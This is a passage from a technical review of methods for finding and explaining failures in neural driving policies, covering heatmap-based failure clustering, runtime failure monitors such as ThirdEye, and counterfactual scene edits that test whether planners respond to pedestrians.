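Here $z_{il}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $l$, for example its activity multiplied by the weight of the connection if that weight is positive. The relevance values of all the neurons in a layer form that layer's heatmap. HUDD then works as follows:

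1. Compute a heatmap of every internal layer for each image on which the network failed.
2. For each layer, measure the distance between every pair of heatmaps (the square root of the summed squared differences).
3. Put each image in its own group and repeatedly merge similar groups, using an automatic rule to choose the final number.
4. Keep the grouping from the layer whose groups are tightest.
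5. Have an engineer look at about five images from each group and identify what they share.

Fahmy and colleagues used internal layers because these tend to be unaffected by irrelevant details such as the background. They tested HUDD on six networks, none of which drove a car. Four each analysed one feature of a driver: gaze direction, closed eyes, head position or facial landmarks. Of the other two, one recognised eyeglasses and one recognised traffic signs. HUDD produced 71 groups for facial landmarks and between 14 and 20 for each of the others. An engineer who viewed five images per group would see between 1.5% and 23% of the failures.

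To check whether the groups were meaningful, Fahmy and colleagues used three networks whose test images came from a simulator with known settings. They counted a group as explained if its images had similar values for some setting, close to a value where they expected failures, such as a gaze angle on the border between two categories. This was true of 13 of 15 groups for gaze, 8 of 14 for closed eyes and 15 of 17 for head position. In the two remaining head-position groups, the faces had visible white teeth, which never appeared in the training images. The grouping had therefore revealed a possible cause of failure that was not on the researchers' list.

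HUDD also selects new training images that resemble each group. Retraining with them raised accuracy by as much as 30 percentage points, but most of that gain came from having more data. Accuracy was 0.3 to 2.1 points higher with HUDD than with the better of two methods that labelled the same number of randomly chosen images.

*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) introduced SEDE, a successor to HUDD that automatically derives expressions describing what the failing images have in common. According to the paper, HUDD found several kinds of problem, including gaps in the training data and poorly defined output categories.

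Attaoui and colleagues then tested whether the heatmaps were necessary by comparing 99 combinations of image description and grouping algorithm on six networks, including the steering network with 7,169 failures. Some combinations used heatmaps, while others used features from a general-purpose image network unrelated to the network under test, and so grouped the failures only by how the images looked.

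The researchers created failures with known causes by altering images that each network handled correctly until it failed. For the steering network, they added noise, blurred the image, darkened it or shrank it inside a black border. They counted a cause as found if at least 90% of the images in one of a method's groups had that alteration. For three of the driver-monitoring networks, they also used failures that they had not created, and identified the likely causes from simulator settings. The table compares HUDD's heatmaps with the features that Attaoui and colleagues recommended, using the same grouping algorithm for both. Purity is the share of images in a group that have its most common cause.

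| Grouping based on | Planted causes found, average of six networks | Planted causes found, steering network | Existing causes found, three networks | Purity for existing causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUDD heatmaps | 76.7% | 3 of 4 | 91% | 92% |
| General image features | 96.7% | 4 of 4 | 100% | 87% |

Attaoui and colleagues attribute the heatmaps' weaker results to the kind of cause they had planted. Darkness and blur affect every pixel, but a heatmap mainly shows which pixels drove the output. If one blurred face has a shadow over the mouth and another has one over the eyes, their heatmaps may differ so much that the software puts them in separate groups, even though blur caused both failures. Low sun or a dirty lens could split up a driving policy's failures in the same way.

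The planted causes also favoured the image features, because each one visibly changed the picture. None of them made a network rely on a spurious cue in an otherwise ordinary scene, where heatmaps ought to have the advantage. The results for existing causes are slightly more favourable to HUDD, whose groups were purer although it missed some causes. An engineer could reasonably group the failures both by heatmap and by image features, since general image features cannot show what the policy relied on.

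None of the best combinations reliably found causes that accounted for less than 5% of the failing images. The recommended method also produced 37 groups for the steering network's four planted causes, so the engineer would have to recognise that many groups had the same cause. The steering test used recorded images and counted an error above about 10 degrees in a single frame as a failure. A car may recover from one such error, or leave the road after a series of smaller ones, so the engineer cannot yet treat these groups as groups of hazards.

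### Turning heatmaps into warnings

To build a monitor that recognises failures before they happen, Mohseni and colleagues trained a second network to predict PilotNet's steering error from its VisualBackProp heatmaps. They used 54,000 images from one front camera. They produced the heatmaps with a poorly trained version of PilotNet, because an accurate one would have made too few errors for the second network to learn from. The second network had the same design as PilotNet and started with its image layers.

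They called a frame unsafe if PilotNet's steering was wrong by more than five degrees. For comparison, they trained another predictor on the camera images themselves. The table shows the share of unsafe frames that each predictor detected.

| Steering angle | Predictor using heatmaps | Predictor using camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30° to 60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60° to 90° | 68% | 68% |

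Heatmaps helped most on gentle curves and gave no advantage on the sharpest turns. Even on gentle curves, the predictor missed more than half of the unsafe frames. The study did not report false alarms, so the detection rates are hard to interpret, because even a useless predictor that raised an alarm on every frame would detect 100% of the errors.

ThirdEye, the monitor that Stocco and colleagues built, doesn't need examples of failure. They tested it on DAVE-2, an NVIDIA steering network closely related to PilotNet, in the Udacity driving simulator. The car's only task was to stay on a track at 30 miles per hour. ThirdEye first learns what heatmaps look like in normal driving:

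1. Compute a SmoothGrad heatmap for each frame of normal driving.
2. Reduce each heatmap to one score. This can be its average brightness, the change in average brightness since the previous frame, or the error when a small network compresses and rebuilds the heatmap.
3. Divide the drive into windows of about one second and take the highest score in each.
4. Fit a probability curve to these scores and set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of normal windows would exceed it.

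During a test drive, the monitor raises an alarm whenever a window's score exceeds the threshold. The first two kinds of score don't record where the bright areas are, so an engineer can use alarms based on them to find when to look, but not what misled the policy.

Stocco and colleagues tested the network, which had learned to drive in sunshine, for 21 laps in severe conditions that included darkness, rain, snow and fog, and for 30 laps in milder rain, snow or fog. They ran another 20 laps in sunny weather with ready-made faulty versions of DAVE-2 from DeepCrime, a tool that deliberately introduces training errors such as wrong labels or an unsuitable learning rate. Altogether the car left the track 349 times, and the faulty networks caused about two-thirds of these failures.

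ThirdEye was compared with SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that uses only the camera image. SelfOracle compresses each image to two numbers and tries to rebuild it. Because it was trained only on normal driving, a poor reconstruction suggests unfamiliar conditions. ThirdEye performed best with the change in brightness or the rebuilding error as its score. With the change in brightness, it detected 99% of failures on average, against 86% for SelfOracle, with warnings one to three seconds ahead. But only 44% of its alarms were correct, against 31% for SelfOracle. The 5% false-alarm rate was a target for sunny driving with a sound network.

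The difference was clearest for the faulty networks, where ThirdEye caught every failure and SelfOracle caught 74%. In one case, a network missed a right-hand bend and drove straight on. ThirdEye's score rose a few seconds earlier. SelfOracle reacted only once the car was off the road, because until then the camera had shown an ordinary sunny track with nothing unusual to detect.

Two of the researchers behind ThirdEye later took part in a comparison that was less favourable to it. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) used simulated laps from the same three sets, with 265 failures. They matched the length of each window to the recording's actual frame rate and chose the best alarm threshold for each monitor. They also tested ensembles, which are several copies of a steering network trained from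 different random starting points. If the copies disagree about the steering angle, the monitor raises an alarm.

| Monitor | Failures caught, 2022 | Alarms that were correct, 2022 | Failures caught, 2024 | Alarms that were correct, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 99% | 44% | 88% | 24% |
| SelfOracle | 86% | 31% | 79% | 60% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | not tested | not tested | 96% | 79% |

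Both studies summarised performance with the $F_3$ score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of failures caught), and gives much more weight to recall:

$$F_3 = \frac{10PR}{9P+R}$$

By this measure, ThirdEye led SelfOracle by 85 to 57 in 2022 but trailed it by 66 to 75 in 2024. SelfOracle used a stricter threshold in the second study, which probably explains part of the reversal. The 2022 gap may also have been smaller than it looked. For severe conditions, Stocco and colleagues reported an $F_3$ of 33 for SelfOracle, but the formula gives 68 for the precision of 23% and recall of 87% they also reported. Averaging over different kinds of weather could explain some of that discrepancy, but the precision and recall figures are safer to compare.

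ThirdEye still outscored SelfOracle on faulty networks, with an $F_3$ of 84 against 57. This result is more relevant to finding faults before deployment, because an image-only monitor can miss a defect in the policy when the road looks normal. But the ensemble of ten scored 95 on the same laps, with no false alarms. ThirdEye also took about 105 times as long per image as the ensembles.

An ensemble requires training the policy several times, which is easy for DAVE-2 but expensive for a modern planner. The ensembles in the study also consisted of newly trained, sound networks. For the laps with faulty networks, they ran on recordings of another network's driving, so their disagreement could show that the situation had become unusual but not what the faulty network was relying on. Other monitors use a policy's internal activity directly, without heatmaps. The ThirdEye results all come from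 one simple steering network and one simulator, in which a failure always meant leaving the track, so they do not show how well a heatmap monitor would predict a planner hitting a pedestrian.

### From a false-alarm rate to alarms per hour

A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but its practical meaning depends on how often the monitor makes a decision. If it judges one window every $w$ seconds and wrongly raises an alarm in a fraction $r$ of normal windows, the expected number of false alarms per hour is:

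$$A = \frac{3600\,r}{w}$$

In a hypothetical 100-hour driving test, a monitor judges one window per second with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It would raise 180 false alarms per hour, or one every 20 seconds, and 18,000 in total. If the policy would fail once every ten hours and the monitor detects 98% of failures, it would give about ten correct warnings, so only about one alarm in 1,800 would be real.

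The share of correct alarms was far higher in the ThirdEye tests, partly because the researchers had chosen conditions and networks that caused hundreds of failures in a short time. A well-developed policy fails much less often, so a much smaller share of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the target Grewal and colleagues used for their best ensembles, the invented car would have 3.6 false alarms per hour, or 360 in total. That would still annoy a safety driver, but an engineer looking for faults in recorded test drives could review 360 short clips in a day or two. The stricter threshold might miss some of the ten failures, so the engineer has to measure the detection rate again.

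The formula gives the number of windows with an alarm, which may be higher than the number of separate incidents. Neighbouring windows look alike, so one odd shadow could trigger several alarms in a row. The rate also applies only to conditions similar to those used to set the threshold. If the engineer set it using drives in sunny weather, safe driving in the rain could trigger alarms far more often, and the engineer would need a separate count from uneventful rainy drives.

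## Editing the scene to see what changes the plan

An engineer can find out how a cyclist affects a policy's plan by erasing the cyclist from the image, running the policy again and comparing the two plans. This is called a counterfactual edit, which changes one element of a scene and holds the rest fixed. It can reveal a hazard that the policy ignores, which a heatmap cannot do reliably. If a pedestrian is standing in the car's path and erasing them doesn't change the plan, their presence made no difference to the plan in that frame.

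### Making an edit and checking it

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose frames in which the element should matter, such as those with a pedestrian close to the car's path. Add some in which it should not, such as those with a pedestrian well away from the road.
2. Change that element only. To remove a pedestrian, software traces their outline and fills the gap with plausible background, which is known as inpainting. If the policy uses other cameras or a laser scanner, remove the pedestrian from those inputs too.
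3. Run an object detector that is not part of the policy on both images. It should find the pedestrian in the original and not in the edited version.
4. Run the policy on both images with the same speed, navigation command and random seed.
5. Measure how far the plan moved, and whether it moved away from the pedestrian or towards them.
6. Repeat the test with an edit that should make no difference, such as inpainting a patch of empty road.

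Image editors fail often enough to make the third step necessary. *TrafficImag* (2026), a benchmark of edited roadside traffic scenes, found that the editor GPT Image 2 succeeded in 90.0% of vehicle removals but only 76.7% of insertions, and other editors showed similar gaps. An inserted vehicle needs the right lane, size, angle and lighting, and its wheels must touch the ground. Removal is therefore the more reliable test, although only insertion can show how a policy responds to a hazard added to an empty road.

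A detector that looks for the pedestrian will not detect that the editor has also moved a lane marking. For *SparseWAM* (2026), two people inspected every edited image to confirm that the edit was complete, the road and other traffic had not changed, and the result looked real. With thousands of images, an engineer could run the detector on all of them and inspect a random sample, plus the images where the plan changed most.

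The engineer also needs a scale for judging the size of a change. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) compares each change in the path with the change caused by blanking the cameras. A shift of 30 centimetres means more if blanking the cameras barely moves the policy's plan. Some related methods delete an object from the policy's internal representation instead of from the image. Others use edited images to interpret internal features, as in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026).

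### Searching for an edit that flips the decision

An engineer who chooses the edit must already suspect what affects the plan. In earlier work on driving images, software instead started from the decision and searched for a small, realistic change to the image that would reverse that decision. The change it found served as the explanation.

In 2022, Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, in *STEEX*, applied this idea to complex street scenes. They used an image generator $G$, which turns a list of numbers $z$ into a picture. If $z_0$ is the list that reproduces the original picture, $M$ the network under test and $y$ the opposite decision, the software looks for the $z$ that minimises:

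$$L_{\text{decision}}\big(M(G(z)),\,y\big) + \lambda\,L_{\text{dist}}(z_0, z)$$

The first term gets smaller as the network's output approaches $y$, and the second gets smaller as $z$ approaches $z_0$. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The generator matters because a search over individual pixels tends to find faint noise that flips the decision but that people can't see, so the result doesn't explain the decision.

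STEEX kept the outline of every object and changed only its appearance. Jacob and his co-authors tested it on a network that decided whether a car could move forward. Changing only the traffic light switched the decision to "move forward", even with a stopped car blocking the way. When they allowed changes only to buildings, green or red gleams on the facades also flipped the decision.

*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removed the restriction on layout. Its generator represents a scene as 40 "blobs", each with its own position, size, angle and appearance, so the search can also move, add or remove a car. But the method first has to redraw the original picture, and in 8.7% of images the redrawing changed the network's decision before the search began. An engineer should therefore compare the final picture with the redrawn one and discard cases in which the redrawing changed the decision.

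Zemni and colleagues also tested whether OCTET helped people find a fault. They trained a network to judge whether a car could turn right, but deliberately flawed it so that another car on the left could also count against turning. They randomly divided 40 volunteers familiar with deep learning into two equal groups. Everyone studied 16 images with the network's decisions, and one group also saw an OCTET picture for each. Both groups then predicted the network's decisions on 12 new images without explanations. The network was wrong on half of these images, so participants could not do well just by judging whether the turn was possible.

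The OCTET group predicted 70% of the decisions correctly, against 52.5% for the control group. Thirteen of its 20 members found the flaw, and nobody in the control group did. The scoring was crude, because it counted anyone who wrote the word "left" as having found the flaw. But Zemni and colleagues published the written answers, and all 13 referred to cars on the left as a factor in the decision. One participant asked whether the training had used mirrored images without swapping their labels.

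The control group had no explanations, so the study does not show that OCTET works better than heatmaps. Explanations like OCTET's have not always helped in other studies. In *ACTER* (2024), explanations that changed the car's earlier actions did not make non-experts better at diagnosing or correcting failures in simulated highway crashes. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reviewed user studies from other fields and found mixed support for such explanations. OCTET's participants had more relevant expertise than ACTER's, and the flaw they were looking for was easy to describe once noticed.

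Seven of the 20 people with OCTET pictures still missed the flaw. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) automates the comparison. One model describes the difference between each original and its edited version, and a language model turns recurring differences into hypotheses. An image editor then adds or removes the suspected cause in new images to measure its effect. On the same flawed network, GIFT estimated the effect of "dense traffic in left lane" at 45%, behind dense traffic in general at 51%. When a language model proposed hypotheses without the edited pictures, it missed the flaw. GIFT therefore helps find cues that nobody thought to edit, but an engineer still has to recognise which item on its list is a fault.

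### Removing a pedestrian from the input of six planners

STEEX, OCTET and GIFT explained networks with yes-or-no outputs. A planner outputs a path, which can change slightly without any decision flipping, so the size and direction of the change matter. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a "check-up" based on such changes and applies it to six released policies. LTF and DiffusionDrive use a front camera and the car's own motion, and DiffusionDriveV2 also uses a laser scanner. SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 are vision-language-action models.

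The check-up makes two edits to each frame. One removes a pedestrian, and the other imitates night by darkening the image, weakening its colours, and adding a blue tint and noise. The night edit leaves every object in place. An independent detector found the pedestrian in all the original images, in 8.5% after removal and in 89.9% after the night edit. As a further control, the researchers inpainted patches of empty road, which had 5% to 17% of the effect of removing the pedestrian.

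If $X^O_t$ is the planned position at time $t$ for the original image, $X^R_t$ the position with the pedestrian removed and $X^N_t$ the position under night-style lighting, the two displacements are:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \lVert X^O_t - X^R_t \rVert \qquad I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \lVert X^O_t - X^N_t \rVert$$

Here $n$ is the number of time points, one every tenth of a second for 2.5 seconds. $F$ measures how much the pedestrian changes the plan, and $I$ measures how much an edit that should be irrelevant changes it. The check-up divides the average $F$ over all frames by the average $I$. A ratio above 1 means the pedestrian changes the plan more, on average, than the lighting does.

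In an invented frame, a car is moving at 5 metres per second and a pedestrian stands in its path 13 metres ahead. The example uses only five time points to keep the arithmetic short. The table gives the distance in metres that the car would have travelled.

| Plan | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.4 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Pedestrian removed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
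| Night-style lighting | 2.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 9.2 | 11.3 |

The original plan differs from the plan without the pedestrian by 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 1.6 and 2.5 metres, so $F$ is 1.1. It differs from the night-style plan by 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.3 metres, so $I$ is 0.6. The ratio $F/I$ for this frame is about 1.8.

The check-up also measures clearance, because $F$ alone does not show whether the pedestrian is safer. If the original plan and the plan without the pedestrian were swapped, $F$ would still be 1.1, but the car would be responding to the pedestrian by driving closer to them. Clearance is the distance to the pedestrian minus 1.4 metres, which accounts for half the car's width and the pedestrian's body. In the example, average clearance is 5.2 metres with the pedestrian visible and 4.1 metres without, a gain of 1.1 metres.

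Yang and colleagues count a response as genuine avoidance if the plan moves by at least 0.5 metres, the average clearance grows by at least 0.5 metres, and $F$ is larger than $I$. The invented policy meets all three conditions.

### How rarely the planners avoided the pedestrian

The main test used 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path. The recorded car was stationary in most of them, so a plan that did not change was usually correct. To create more cases that required a reaction, the researchers reran each scene with the speed input set to 4 and then 8 metres per second. Testing six policies at three speeds gave 4,428 cases. In 787 of them, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be.

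Only 15 of those 787 responses, or 1.9%, were genuine avoidance. The median gain in clearance was 3 centimetres or less for every policy. The test for avoidance was lenient, because the researchers had no relit plans at the artificial speeds and could not require $F$ to exceed $I$.

The artificial speeds are an obvious weakness, because images recorded by a stationary car do not fit a speed of 8 metres per second, and planners such as VAD rely heavily on their speed input. At the recorded speeds, however, the researchers found avoidance in one of the 53 cases that needed it, also 1.9%, though the sample is very small. Unfamiliar images do not explain the low rate well either, because SimLingo was the only one of the six planners for which these scenes were out of distribution.

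The open-loop design is a more serious limitation, because a moving car keeps replanning and might brake as the pedestrian gets closer. The test shows that these plans hardly responded when a pedestrian required it, but only a closed-loop test could establish whether the cars would have hit 98% of the pedestrians.

When plans did move, they often moved the wrong way. At the recorded speeds, the pedestrian changed the plan noticeably in 121 cases. Clearance increased in 43 of these and decreased in 42. SimLingo's plans moved towards the pedestrian 32 times and away 13 times. SimLingo had learned to drive in the CARLA simulator, so the switch to real images may partly explain this.

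### The five exams

The check-up turns these comparisons into five measures, which Yang and colleagues call exams. Exposure is the length $L$ of the planned path divided by the length of the human driver's path $H$, taking the median over frames:

$$\text{Exposure} = \operatorname{median}\frac{L(X^O)}{L(H)}$$

Hazard sensitivity measures how much safer the plan is with the pedestrian visible. It uses only cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian comes within a metre of them:

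$$HS = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[\Delta A + \Delta C + \Delta T + \tanh(\Delta S)\right]$$

Each $\Delta$ is the value with the pedestrian visible minus the value with the pedestrian removed. $A$ is 1 if the plan never touches the pedestrian and 0 if it does. $C$ is the smallest clearance in metres, limited to between 0 and 1. $T$ is the time before the plan first comes within a metre of the pedestrian, divided by 2.5 seconds, or 1 if it never does. $S$ is the average clearance in metres, counting anything above 10 as 10. Tanh keeps the contribution of $S$ between −1 and 1.

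In the invented frame, $A$ and $C$ both rise from 0 to 1. $T$ stays at 1, because even without the pedestrian the plan comes within a metre only at the last time point. $S$ rises by 1.1, which tanh converts to 0.80. Hazard sensitivity is therefore 2.80 divided by 4, or 0.70.

Scaling tests whether that benefit grows with the danger. It is the rank correlation between hazard sensitivity and the braking needed to stop in time, for a car at speed $v$ and a pedestrian at distance $d$:

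$$a_{\text{req}} = \frac{v^2}{2\max(d-2,\ 0.5)}$$

The invented car would need to brake at about 1.1 metres per second squared, which is gentle.

Specificity applies to frames in which the plan keeps at least a metre clear even without the pedestrian, so that removing them should change nothing:

$$SP = e^{-F/0.5}$$

A specificity score of 1 means the plan did not move. A shift of 1.1 metres, like the one in the example, would score 0.11 if the pedestrian had been safely out of the way. A policy that ignores all pedestrians gets a perfect score, so specificity is meaningless without hazard sensitivity.

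The fifth exam, lighting, is the ratio of average $F$ to average $I$. The table shows the results on nuScenes frames from Boston and Singapore. The researchers chose the reference values themselves and did not derive them from accident data.

| Exam | Reference | DiffusionDrive | LTF | DiffusionDriveV2 | SimLingo | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 2.19 | 1.01 | 1.13 |
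| Hazard sensitivity | at least 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Scaling | above 0 | −0.28 | −0.13 | 0.23 | −0.22 | −0.18 | −0.23 |
| Specificity | at least 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Lighting | above 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

Hazard sensitivity was between 0.00 and 0.10 for all six policies. When the researchers replaced the policy's plan with the human driver's actual path, the score was 0.57. That score is only a rough guide, because a person's path differs from a policy's for many reasons besides the pedestrian. Four of the policies were also working outside their training data on these frames, but the other two, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5, were not, and they scored 0.02 and 0.01.

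The exposure results help explain which policies hit pedestrians. With the speed set to 8 metres per second, SimLingo's plans collided with the pedestrian in 40.5% of cases and DiffusionDrive's in 7.6%. Removing the pedestrian from the images changed the collision rate by no more than 3.9 percentage points for any policy. DiffusionDrive was safer mainly because its plans were short, rather than because it reacted to the pedestrian. An engineer who retrained it to make faster progress could remove that protection without noticing.

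The lighting ratios are less alarming than they look, because relighting changes every pixel while removing a pedestrian changes only a small area. A milder darkening would have produced higher ratios. The edit is also not a real night scene, and a careful driver might well slow down in the dark. Planning to speed up is harder to justify. Under night-style lighting, DiffusionDrive planned to drive 37% faster, SimLingo 16% faster and LTF 12% faster, and their plans passed 24 to 47 centimetres closer to the pedestrian. DiffusionDriveV2, the only one with a laser scanner, planned to drive 8% slower.

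### Moving from Boston to Singapore

A company choosing a policy for a new city would want to know whether a diagnosis from one place holds in another. Yang and colleagues used 88 frames from Boston, where traffic keeps right, to make seven predictions about 148 frames from Singapore, where it keeps left. They fixed the predictions before calculating any Singapore results. The test covered five policies and left out Alpamayo-1.5, which NVIDIA released too late to include.

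Four predictions held:

- Relighting changed the plans more than removing the pedestrian did, for every policy.
- The policies kept nearly the same order for exposure, with a rank correlation of 0.90.
- They kept roughly the same order for specificity, with a correlation of 0.60 and SimLingo again the lowest.
- SimLingo collided most often, and its collision rate was nearly the same with the pedestrian removed.

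The specificity result only just reached the 0.60 threshold. A random ordering of the five policies would reach it about one time in six, although the prediction also required SimLingo to come last.

Three of the predictions failed. The first was that the confidence interval for hazard sensitivity would stay entirely below 0.15. DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 scored 0.09 and 0.11 in Singapore, but their intervals extended to 0.18 and 0.20. The second was that more than 70% of the individual scores would stay within their Boston intervals, but only 60% did. The third concerned a measure of how the two edits' effects align, and the researchers have since dropped that measure. An engineer can therefore carry over some rankings from one city to the next, but should measure the values again.

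To estimate how many frames each finding needs, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples from 170 frames and recorded how much the results varied. They fitted the spread for a sample of $n$ frames with this formula:

$$\text{sd}(n) = a\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{170}}$$

The constant $a$ is larger for measures that vary more from frame to frame. The spread falls to zero at 170 because only one sample is then possible.

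| Finding | Frames needed |
|---|---|
| Relighting changes the plan more than the pedestrian does | up to 14 |
| Planned distance differs from the human's | up to 51 for four policies, hundreds to thousands for AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 |
| Order of the six policies by exposure | about 10 |
| Order of the six policies by specificity | about 40 |
| Hazard sensitivity differs from zero | 57 to 1,326, with no usable estimate for SimLingo |

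Hazard sensitivity, the finding that matters most for safety, requires the most frames to measure because few frames contain a pedestrian who requires a reaction. For four policies, the estimated number of frames needed exceeds the 170 available. These figures describe precision within one collection of frames, so a result that settles after 14 frames could still differ in another city.

### Comparing the exams with simpler measures

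In the same check-up, the policies' ranking by EPDMS, the leaderboard metric, on the 783 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore had almost no relation to their ranking on the 246 scenes with a pedestrian nearby (rank correlation −0.09). AutoVLA fell from first to fifth and DiffusionDriveV2 from third to last. Displacement error on nuScenes was also a poor indicator of whether a policy was using the pedestrian, because removing the pedestrian changed the error by at most 7 centimetres.

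Yang and colleagues then looked for measures that could predict how often each policy would keep at least 1.5 seconds away from the pedestrian in the Singapore NAVSIM scenes.

| Measure from other data | Rank correlation with keeping clear |
|---|---|
| NAVSIM leaderboard score | 0.09 |
| nuScenes displacement error | 0.43 |
| Close approaches to pedestrians in Boston | 0.77 |
| Collisions with pedestrians on nuScenes | 0.81 |
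| Specificity, from edited Boston frames | 0.83 |

Specificity was the best of the five exams, but its lead over a plain count of collisions isn't meaningful with six policies, and the researchers picked it out after seeing the results. An engineer who only wants to choose the safest of several policies could count collisions and close approaches in scenes with pedestrians, without editing any images.

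The edits help explain a policy's collision count. DiffusionDrive and a policy that yields to pedestrians could have equally few collisions, and removing the pedestrian would distinguish them. This test also gives the engineer a prediction to check: DiffusionDrive will hit more pedestrians if retraining makes its plans longer.

### Removing every object in turn

The check-up starts from the suspicion that policies neglect pedestrians. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) took a broader approach, removing each detected object separately. They took the most crowded frame from each of 210 nuScenes scenes and made 3,062 edited images for Alpamayo 1, an earlier version of the model in the check-up. Since Alpamayo can produce different paths from the same input, they averaged several paths before comparing the original with the edited version. Apart from this averaging, their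 main measure, average deviation, is calculated like $F$.

| Object removed | Number | Average deviation | Deviation at the end of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m | 1.89 m |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.54 m | 1.45 m |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m | 1.42 m |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m | 1.40 m |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 m | 1.32 m |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m | 0.98 m |

Some of these results are reassuring. Traffic lights had a large effect for their size, and removing a red light changed the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one. But software could identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights. Other results make little sense for a driving policy. Fire hydrants ranked above people, and in one scene a tennis racket had more effect than any other object. In another, a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one stepping into the car's path.

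The rankings were too unstable for an engineer to conclude that the tennis racket was a spurious cue. When Panda and colleagues repeated the test with three random seeds, only 39.7% of the objects in a scene's top three stayed there, and only 5.7% of all objects kept exactly the same rank. The averages for common types of object are more reliable than the result for any single object.

Panda and colleagues also found that 49.3% of object removals brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's. They suggest that the model responds to the scene as a whole and combines evidence from several objects. The result could also be due to chance. The human drove with all the objects present, so removing one that mattered should usually make the match worse, whereas a random shift would improve it about half the time. Among the objects with the largest effects, the size of the shift was almost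 unrelated to whether the match got better or worse (correlation 0.03).

The set-up may have added to the instability. The researchers gave the model a single still image from the front camera and blanked the other cameras, although the model normally uses several views. They also compared its internal activity before and after each edit, and found that the module that produces the path magnified the differences it received from the language model by average factors of 115 to 180, depending on the type of object. A slight flaw in the inpainting could therefore also have moved the path.

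This kind of search would be more useful for finding faults if the engineer also ran the unedited image many times with different seeds and ignored any object whose removal changes the path no more than a new seed does. It would also help to remove objects in groups. At a crossing with two red lights and a pedestrian, each is a sufficient reason to stop, so removing one may change nothing even if the policy uses all three. Removing both lights but leaving the pedestrian would test whether the policy stops for a person without a red light.

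## Finding objects that influence the plan but cannot affect the car

Erasing an object from a camera image requires a good image editor, and flaws in the edit can also change the plan. With many planners, it is simpler to delete the object after detection. These planners first detect the objects around the car and keep an internal vector, called a query, for each one, along with its position, speed, type and the detector's confidence. An engineer can delete a single query, rerun the planning step and measure how much the plan changes. This can reveal that the plan depends on something that could not affect the car, such as a mailbox beside the road.

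### Deleting one object at a time

If $f(Q)$ is the plan made from all the queries $Q$, and $f(Q_{\setminus i})$ is the plan made without object $i$, the object's influence is the distance between the two plans:

$$r_i = \lVert f(Q) - f(Q_{\setminus i}) \rVert_2$$

In practice, the engineer replaces the query with zeros or an average query. As with covered images, part of the change in the plan may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing object.

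A plan can also change for trivial reasons. In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) studied PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives a list of objects from the CARLA simulator instead of camera images. In 99% of cases, reordering the same objects changed the planned speed by up to 2.0 metres per second and shifted the path by up to 1.5 metres on average. They therefore counted an object as relevant only if deleting it changed the speed or path by more than these amounts. This excludes most false alarms, but also real influences smaller than the effect of reordering.

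They used this standard to test attention weights, which *PlanT* (2022), the paper on the planner's first version, had used to identify the most relevant object in a scene. Across more than 80,000 simulated scenes, attention worked well only on straight single-lane roads with one relevant object, where the most sensitive version found that object 98.3% of the time. In scenes with two relevant objects, it found about 48% of them. Attention also picked out many objects that had no effect. Even at the most selective setting, when it picked out a single object on a straight single-lane road, that object was relevant only 27.9% of the time. At one intersection, it highlighted the car ahead, which was already leaving, and missed a car crossing the planner's path. Deletion takes an extra run for each object, but it directly measures that object's effect on the plan.

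### Telling a false cue from a real hazard

Some objects, such as the car in front, should influence the plan, so a large influence is not in itself a fault. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, describe a response that is right in one place and wrong in another. Their planner had learned to steer around construction sites in its lane. When they moved a site to the opposite lane, the planner still steered as if the site were in its way. When they removed the cones and left the warning sign, it did not react at all. It had apparently learned to respond to cones in the same way wherever they stood. Yet it scored 92.4 on Bench2Drive, the highest of the learned planners they compared.

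Deleting the cones would probably change the plan in both positions, so an engineer could not tell from the size of the change which response was wrong. Comparing responses across conditions does not always help either. If drivers in the training data braked near mailboxes in every city and in all weather, a policy could respond to mailboxes as consistently as it does to pedestrians. To distinguish the two responses, the engineer needs information from outside the training data.

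### How CADET scores an object

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, take that information from simple physics. CADET (Causal Auditing and Deconfounding at Test-time) looks for objects with a large influence on the plan but little physical ability to affect the car. It works on a finished planner without retraining:

1. Delete each object in turn and measure its influence. Divide by the largest influence in the frame, which gives a normalised influence $\tilde{I}_i$ between 0 and 1.
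2. Calculate the object's physical relevance $\rho_i$, also between 0 and 1.
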